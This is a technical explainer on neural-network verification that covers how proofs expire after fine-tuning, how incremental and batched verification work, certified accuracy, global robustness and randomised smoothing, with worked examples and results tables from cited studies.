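| Verifier | Control, average | ReluSplitter, average | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, timeouts |
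|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 1 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 13 |

For most tools, the control networks took about as long to verify as the originals, so the undecided neurons, rather than the larger size, were the main cause of the slowdown. The medians are much lower than the averages because many claims remained easy to check while a few became extremely slow. On image classifiers with convolutional layers, 55 rewritten problems timed out, and only 7 of them could be solved with a 20-minute limit.

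No verifier returned "holds" for one version of a network and "violated" for the other. Alpha-beta-CROWN barely slowed down on the collision-avoidance networks, probably because splitting the ranges of five inputs works well regardless of the hidden neurons.

Whether a verifier answers "unknown" can therefore depend on how the network is written. If we know that two networks compute the same function, we can prove the claim for the one that is easier to verify, and the proof also applies to the other, apart from rounding differences.

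### When an answer expires

Most updates change the function the network computes. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, pruning removes weights or neurons that seem unimportant, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. After any of these, a verifier's earlier answer of "holds" is no longer a proof about the network in use, even if test accuracy has stayed the same.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight from h1 to score A from 1 to 0.9:

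| Input | Original margin for A | New margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |

The centre still gets label A, so a point check there passes. But there is now a tie at (1.4, 0.6), so the claim for epsilon = 0.4 is false.

Changes to preprocessing are easier to overlook, because the network file stays the same. Suppose a photograph used to reach the network as (1, 1), and a new version of the software halves every value first. The proof about the square around (1, 1) is still correct, but the photograph now arrives as (0.5, 0.5), a point outside that square where the two labels tie. It's sensible to store the preprocessing settings and a checksum of the network file with every answer, so that a later user can tell whether either has changed.

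A "violated" result also applies only to the network that was checked, but testing an old counterexample on the new network takes only one run. If the counterexample still breaks the output condition, the claim is still false. If it doesn't, there may be other counterexamples, so a network repaired by retraining needs a new proof.

Sometimes the old proof leaves enough room for a small change. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, give a formula for changes to the weights of the last layer. It compares the proved lower bound on the margin with the most that such a change could move it. For the example with epsilon = 0.4, the proved bound is 0.2. The hidden outputs are at most 2.8 and 0.8, and the margin is score A minus score B:

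```
size of (2.8, 0.8)  =  square root of (2.8^2 + 0.8^2)   =  2.91
size of (1, -1)     =  square root of (1^2 + 1^2)       =  1.41

allowed change      =  0.2 / (1.41 x 2.91)              =  about 0.048
```

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. Changing all four output weights by 0.02 has size 0.04, which is below the limit, so the claim still holds and the verifier doesn't need to be run again. The change of 0.1 in the fine-tuning example is above the limit. Most updates change earlier layers, which the formula doesn't cover.

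### Reusing an earlier proof

When a new proof is necessary, incremental verification uses the old one to find it faster. Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN for verifiers that use branch and bound. It works like this:

1. Verify the original network and save the tree of splits, with the bound for each piece.
2. Remove the splits that barely improved the bounds.
3. Start verifying the new network from the pieces at the ends of the remaining branches.
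4. If a piece needs more splitting, prefer the ReLUs whose splits helped most last time.

In the example with epsilon = 0.4, the old proof splits into two cases, h2 on and h2 off. If the weight from h1 to score A changes from 1 to 0.97, the verifier can check those two cases directly, without first trying the whole square. The lowest margins are 0.14 with h2 on and 0.164 with h2 off. Both are positive, so the claim holds.

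Reusing the old tree is safe because it supplies only a list of cases that together cover the region. The verifier computes every bound again for the new network, so a badly chosen list makes verification slower but can't make a false claim look true.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks quantised to 16 and 8 bits, and on networks in which they had randomly changed every weight by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster it was than starting again, so a number below 1 means that reuse was slower:

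| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

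The average speed-up was a factor of 2.4 for the quantised image classifiers and 3.8 for the collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43, because IVAN reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28. Verifying easy claims became only a little faster, or slightly slower.

After larger changes to a network, the splits that worked for the old version are often poor choices for the new one. Reusing them will probably help even less when the new network is trained from a different seed, since a neuron in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

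The speed-ups from reusing the old tree are useful but modest. The baseline verifier for the image classifiers solved linear programs on CPUs, and switching to a faster verifier could save more time than this reuse does. Ugare and colleagues also tried starting the solver Gurobi from an earlier solution, but this made little difference.

Pruning that removes neurons causes a further problem, because the old tree may contain splits on ReLUs that no longer exist. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that instead uses conflicts from the original network to guide the search in the compressed one. A conflict is a combination of on and off ReLUs that the verifier found to be impossible.

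Conflicts are easier to reuse when the network stays the same and only the claim changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) studies this case. In the square with epsilon = 0.4, h1 can't be off because x1 + x2 is at least 1.2. The same is true in every smaller square around (1, 1), so a verifier can keep this fact as it tries smaller values of epsilon. It can't assume the same for a larger square, because with epsilon = 1.2, for example, x1 + x2 can be as low as -0.4, and h1 can switch off.

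## Claims about many regions, pairs of inputs and proportions

A proof about one ball has limited use for someone who runs a classifier, because the next photograph will lie outside that ball. Researchers therefore usually try to prove the same claim for a ball around each image in a test set and report how often they succeed.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the surrounding region claim. Ladner and colleagues report it for six image classifiers from certified training. Alpha-beta-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy:

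| Images and epsilon | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
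| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The network in the top row labels 8,354 of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved the claim for 6,604 of them and ran out of time on 658. The other 1,092 have a counterexample somewhere in their ball. (A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so it shouldn't cause a timeout.) Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly throughout their balls, whether or not anyone can prove it. For this network, it lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

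The width of this range matters when we compare networks. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 leads the wide one by almost six points in certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14% of the wide network's claims. The wide network may be more robust, depending on how many of those claims are true. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so we can't tell from the table which network is more robust in any pair.

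An incomplete verifier leaves a wider range because it fails to prove some true claims that a complete one would prove. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), nobody can observe which unproved inputs are robust. For this reason, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, prefer complete verifiers for comparing networks.

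Certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network labels correctly, so it also differs from the share of inputs around which the label stays constant. A network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust around every image, but its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set would be 10%, because only 1,000 of the 10,000 images are cats.

### Inputs outside the tested balls

The proofs behind a certified accuracy of 66.04% cover only the balls around 6,604 images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the balls around all 10,000 test images together fill less than one part in 10^5,539 of the input space. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but new photographs also fall outside the balls. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. Even the closest pair differs by 0.33 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so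 balls with an epsilon below 0.165 don't touch.

If the test images are a random sample of the photographs the network will receive, we can still predict that the same verifier will be able to prove the claim about the surrounding ball for about 65.1% to 67.0% of future photographs (a 95% confidence interval). The prediction doesn't identify those photographs, and it fails if the network starts to receive a different kind of image.

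A user who needs a guarantee for a new photograph can run the verifier when it arrives. Nobody has labelled the photograph yet, so the verifier can only prove that the classifier gives every image within epsilon of it the same label. If an attacker made the photograph by changing each pixel of an original by at most epsilon, that proof also covers the original, so the attack hasn't changed the label. But for networks like those in the table, the user may wait 1,000 seconds and still get "unknown".

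### Verifying balls in groups

Verifying a whole test set takes a lot of computing. The 2,994 timeouts in the table, at 1,000 seconds each, add up to almost 35 days. Proving the claim for several balls at once can save time.

We can't simply draw a larger box around two balls, because it would also contain everything between them. Take the example network and the squares around (1, 1) and (0, 2) with epsilon = 0.2. Label A wins everywhere in both, but the smallest rectangle that contains them also contains (-0.2, 0.8), where B wins. The squares look much more alike after the hidden layer:

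```
square around (1, 1)     h1 from 1.6 to 2.4     h2 from 0 to 0.4
square around (0, 2)     h1 from 1.6 to 2.4     h2 = 0

margin for A  =  h1 - h2 - 1  >=  1.6 - 0.4 - 1  =  0.2
```

The hidden values of the square around (0, 2) all lie within the ranges for the other square, so a single calculation proves both claims.

BaVerLy, the verifier that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built, applies this idea to small groups of balls:

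1. Run the network on the centre of each ball, and group centres that have the same label and similar activation patterns.
2. Analyse each ball separately up to some intermediate layer.
3. Merge the results and try to prove the rest for the whole group.
4. If this fails, take out the ball that seems to be causing the problem, analyse it alone and continue with the others.

Verifying a large group can take longer than verifying its balls separately, because merging them makes more ReLUs undecided. BaVerLy therefore learns during the run which group sizes work best. On digit and photograph classifiers, it was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying one ball at a time. In the best case, the time fell from 24 hours to 6.

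A related method stores the proved ranges at an intermediate layer as a template. If the ranges for a later claim fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This helps most when a huge number of claims must be proved for one image. For example, "changing any three pixels, by any amount, never changes the label" covers 80 million regions for a 784-pixel image, one for each choice of three pixels. Verifiers reduce this number by using larger sets of pixels that together include every trio, since a proof for a larger set covers all the trios in it.

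In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) modelled how much time templates can save. Suppose a network has seven layers and 60% of the claims fit a template after layer 2. The verifier skips five sevenths of the work for each of those claims, which saves 43% in total. Verification is then at most 1.75 times faster, and the time needed to build and check templates reduces that speedup.

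It is often less than that. A template has to allow for every ReLU that is undecided in any of the claims it covers. If the undecided ReLUs differ between claims, a template wide enough for all of them may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tests a few claims beforehand to decide where to put templates and whether to use them. It was only 1.13 times faster on average than the previous template method, although this saved seven hours over the experiment.

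### Finding larger regions

Grouping makes verification faster but doesn't cover any new inputs. To cover more inputs, some researchers use a program to choose the regions. In 2018, Gopinath and colleagues presented DeepSafe, which groups known inputs with the same label into clusters and uses a verifier to check whether the network gives that label throughout a region around each cluster. In their 2026 work on global robustness, Athavale and colleagues mention other researchers who use regions in which every input has the same activation pattern.

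A program can also search for a better centre. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer programming to find the counterexample nearest to a given input. The distance between the two is the radius of the largest safe ball around that input. The program then looks for counterexamples in other directions and moves the centre towards the middle of the safe area.

Suppose the example network's inputs may range from 0 to 2. Around (1, 1), the claim for A holds for every epsilon below 0.5. If we move the centre to (1.25, 1.25), it holds for every epsilon below 0.75, so the safe square can have more than twice the area. It can't grow further around that centre because it reaches inputs labelled B on one side and the limit of 2 on the other. A second version of LEVIS collects many such balls to cover an irregular safe area.

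The method depends on finding the nearest counterexample. If the search returns one that is further away, the ball may contain a closer one, which would make the proof wrong. Chehade and colleagues also describe a search that is up to six times as fast but finds the nearest counterexample only under certain conditions. Its errors in their experiments stayed within 0.004, but it is still safer to check the final ball with a verifier.

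### Claims about every possible state

A few claims do cover every permitted input. The competition's cersyve problems come from control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the complete state of a system. Besides the controller, each task has a network called a safety certificate, which marks some of the states as safe. Ladner and colleagues list two properties to prove for all states within fixed limits:

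- Constraint satisfaction: every state that the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety rules.
- Forward invariance: if the system is in a safe state, its next state is also safe.

Together, they imply that a system starting in a safe state never breaks the rules. The file combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and a verifier can divide a space of six dimensions or fewer.

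Such a proof is only as reliable as its description of the physical system. Another problem set, about keeping a small drone stable, uses a neural network to approximate the drone's motion. A proof about that network's approximation may not hold for the real drone, which may behave differently.

The two control properties are the same for every state. Image classifiers have far more inputs, but the more basic problem is that the required label varies from image to image and nobody can write down a rule for it. A claim about all images therefore needs a condition that doesn't mention the correct label.

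### Why strict global robustness fails

One such condition is that similar images should get the same label, wherever they are in the input space X:

```
for every x and y in X:   if |x - y| <= epsilon, then f(x) = f(y)
```

This is the strict version of global robustness. Unlike local robustness, it lets both inputs vary. The example network already breaks it for epsilon = 0.02:

```
(0.51, 0.51)     h1 = 1.02,  h2 = 0     margin for A =  0.02     label A
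(0.49, 0.49)     h1 = 0.98,  h2 = 0     margin for A = -0.02     label B
```

A classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected input space can't meet the strict condition, however small epsilon is and however well the classifier is trained. Suppose we walk from an input with label A to one with label B in steps no longer than epsilon. The label has to change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step are a counterexample. A classifier can meet the condition only if it always gives the same label, or if gaps wider than epsilon separate the inputs with different labels.

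### Exempting inputs with low confidence

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, get around this by ignoring inputs about which the classifier is unsure. Its confidence is the probability that softmax gives to the winning label. A classifier's scores are continuous, so two labels have almost equal scores near the boundary between them, and with two labels the confidence there is close to 50%. The researchers study two versions of the condition, where tau is a confidence threshold:

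```
asymmetric    if |x - y| <= epsilon and x has confidence above tau,
              then f(x) = f(y)

symmetric     if |x - y| <= epsilon and both x and y have confidence above tau,
              then f(x) = f(y)
```

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change to the photograph changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this pair of images violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. The symmetric condition makes sense if the system passes every label with less than 80% confidence to a person, who would look at the altered image.

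In the example network, the asymmetric condition holds over the whole plane for epsilon up to about 0.2, and the symmetric condition for epsilon up to about 0.4. A confidence above 60% requires a margin of more than ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and a change of epsilon in each input can change the margin by at most 2 × epsilon. To break the asymmetric condition, the margin must fall from 0.405 to zero. To break the symmetric one, it must go from 0.405 for one label to 0.405 for the other, which is twice the change.

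These guarantees depend on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the labels. If we multiply both scores by 1,000, the network is almost 100% confident at (0.51, 0.51) and (0.49, 0.49), and both conditions fail for epsilon = 0.02. If we divide them by 1,000 instead, no input between 0 and 2 reaches 60% confidence. Both conditions then hold for those inputs, but only because they exempt all of them. Someone who relies on such a proof should check that the network gives some confident answers and that those answers are usually correct.

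### Why comparing two runs costs more

Verifying global robustness involves two runs of the network on two unknown inputs, whereas local robustness involves only one run because the label at the centre is known. Each ReLU can be on or off in either run, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 4^n on/off combinations instead of 2^n. The inputs also range over a large space, so few ReLUs are on for every input or off for every input.

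An obvious approach is to bound each run separately and subtract the results, but this ignores the fact that the inputs are close together. Take the example network with inputs from 0 to 1. The margin for A ranges from -1 to 1, so two separate runs could differ by as much as 2. We get a much better bound by following the differences through the network. For epsilon = 0.1, let d1 and d2 be the changes in the two inputs:

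```
change in h1  =  d1 + d2                 (h1 is on everywhere)
change in h2  lies between 0 and d1 - d2

change in margin  =  (d1 + d2) - (change in h2)
```

A straight-line bound on the change in h2 limits the change in the margin to 0.3. If we split on the sign of d1 - d2, we get a bound of 0.2 in both cases, which is exact.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits in this way, on whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative. The paper's version of global robustness requires that a score never change by more than a limit delta when the inputs change by at most epsilon. This property can hold across a boundary between labels, so it needs no confidence threshold.

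With a proof of this kind, one run of the network can also establish local robustness around a new input. If no score can change by more than delta, no margin can change by more than 2 × delta. So if the input's margin is larger than 2 × delta, every point in its epsilon-ball gets the same label, as long as the ball lies within the region that the proof covers.

Claims about pairs are also useful for properties other than robustness. For example, some of the competition's networks estimate how many records a database search will return, and the claims require a larger input to give a larger estimate.

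### What verifiers can prove about pairs

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues could verify confidence-based global robustness only for networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, handles much larger ones. The table shows some of its results with a time limit of two hours:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Epsilon | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | Holds, 1.5 s | Holds, 2.0 s |
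| Particle detection at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | Timed out | Holds, 58 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | Timed out | Holds, 6,914 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | Holds, 182 s | Holds, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Violated, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | Timed out | Holds, 11 s |

The activity network uses wearable sensor data to guess what someone is doing, such as walking or standing. Each sensor value runs from -1 to 1, so an epsilon of 0.01 is one two-hundredth of the range. The proof covers the whole box of sensor values, even with 561 inputs. The network's training method tends to make verification easier, and TwoSafe needed no splits for any claim it proved about the network. The collision-avoidance network is smaller but needed 168,798 splits at the 60% threshold.

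The collision-avoidance result is also not fully global, because it covers only situations in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower, as in property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach the confidence threshold and found some for every network except the collision-avoidance one. Its guarantee may therefore hold only because no input it covers reaches the threshold.

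SABRE handles larger networks but smaller regions. The table shows how many claims its starting method, RaVeN, solved without splitting, and how many more SABRE solved by splitting:

| Networks | Neurons | Time limit | Claims | Solved without splitting | Solved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 305 | 7 minutes | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 minutes | 156 | 31 | 54 |
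| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 minutes | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 30 to 120 minutes | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 to 120 minutes | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together, the two methods solved 319 of the 817 claims, or 39%. For the image networks, each claim covered only a small fraction of possible images, because both inputs had to lie in a small box around one photograph, with each pixel at most 12/256 from its original value.

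On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting on differences solved 67 additional claims, compared with 12 for ordinary branch and bound, which splits on single neurons. But on the photographs, the ordinary method solved more, with 28 against 23. SABRE is incomplete, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether a ReLU is on or off.

### How much of a region gets the wrong label

When a few wrong labels are acceptable, a claim can limit their share, such as "at most 1% of the region is misclassified". For the square around (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.51, the claim that every input is labelled A is false, but the 1% claim is true because only 0.985% of the square is not labelled A.

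To get this figure exactly, we have to find every linear piece of the network, measure the part of each where the margin isn't positive and add up the results. This is harder than looking for one counterexample. In the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the formula, and complexity theorists generally believe that counting all the solutions is much harder than deciding whether one exists.

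We can often prove a limit on the share without measuring it exactly. A verifier divides the region into boxes and bounds the margin in each. For the square with epsilon = 0.6, four boxes already give a fairly good answer:

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Result | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | A never wins | 8.3% |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 | A always wins | 75.0% |
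| 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | A wins, except for ties along the bottom edge | 13.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Undecided | 2.8% |

The ties have no area, so the misclassified share must lie between 8.3% and 11.1%. The exact figure is 8.7%. These bounds are proved, and more cuts would narrow the range. Athavale and colleagues describe FairQuant, a tool that uses the same idea to find a lower limit on the percentage of inputs that a network treats fairly. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of values in each input, so cutting every pixel's range in an image isn't practical.

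### Sampling with a confidence level

Random sampling also works for images, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of input variables. If 10 of 1,000 random points from a region get the wrong label, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.7% of the region is misclassified. This supports a claim of "at most 2%" but not one of "at most 1%". With no wrong labels among n points, the limit would be about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 points. In the square with epsilon = 0.51, where the true misclassified share is 0.985%, we would need about 1.2 million samples for an even chance of confirming the 1% claim.

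A method with 95% confidence gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. Across 1,000 regions, an average of up to 50 limits could be too low, so each claim in a large set needs a much higher confidence level.

The verifiers NNV and n2v include a related method called conformal prediction, which can handle larger networks than their exact methods. In its simplest form, it bounds the chance that the next random input will have a lower margin than any sampled so far. Suppose we draw 999 points and the lowest margin among them is 0.05. If we draw one more point in the same way, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest margin, leaving aside ties. The chance that the new point has a margin below 0.05 is therefore at most one in a thousand. This bound holds on average over repeated draws of all 1,000 points, and it doesn't rule out counterexamples, so users of these tools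 need to check which method produced an answer.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its guarantee covers every input in a ball. It achieves this by replacing the classifier with a new one, which works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every number in the input. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma.
2. Run the original classifier on the noisy copy and record the label.
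3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.

Let f be the original classifier and g the smoothed one, which always chooses the label that noisy copies are most likely to get. If that label has a probability p above 50%, then g gives the same label to every input within this straight-line distance:

```
radius  =  sigma x z(p)
```

Here z(p) is defined so that a normal variable has probability p of being less than z(p) standard deviations above its mean. For example, z(0.977) is about 2. The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of wrong labels, in which they fill everything beyond a flat boundary. For the winning label to have probability p, that boundary must be z(p) standard deviations from the input. If the input moves less than that distance, more than half of its noisy copies still get the same label.

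For the example network at (1, 1) with sigma = 0.25, a noisy copy gets label A with probability p = 97.6%, which gives a radius of 0.496. In practice, we have to estimate p by sampling. If 9,763 of 10,000 noisy copies get label A, the radius is about 0.47 with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee applies to g, not f. At (0.51, 0.51), f answers A, but only about 39% of noisy copies get A, because B lies on most sides of that point. So g answers B. Someone who certifies g and then uses f, perhaps because f is faster, has no guarantee. Using g takes thousands of runs of f per image, and because it relies on random samples, it has a small chance of returning a label other than the certified one.

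Smoothing doesn't need the network's weights, so it works for networks too large for a verifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the radius formula in 2019, reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet photographs at a straight-line distance of 0.5. We can't compare this directly with the epsilon-balls in the certified accuracy table. Each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. Within that distance, an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level, while an attacker who changes only one can move it by half of its full range.
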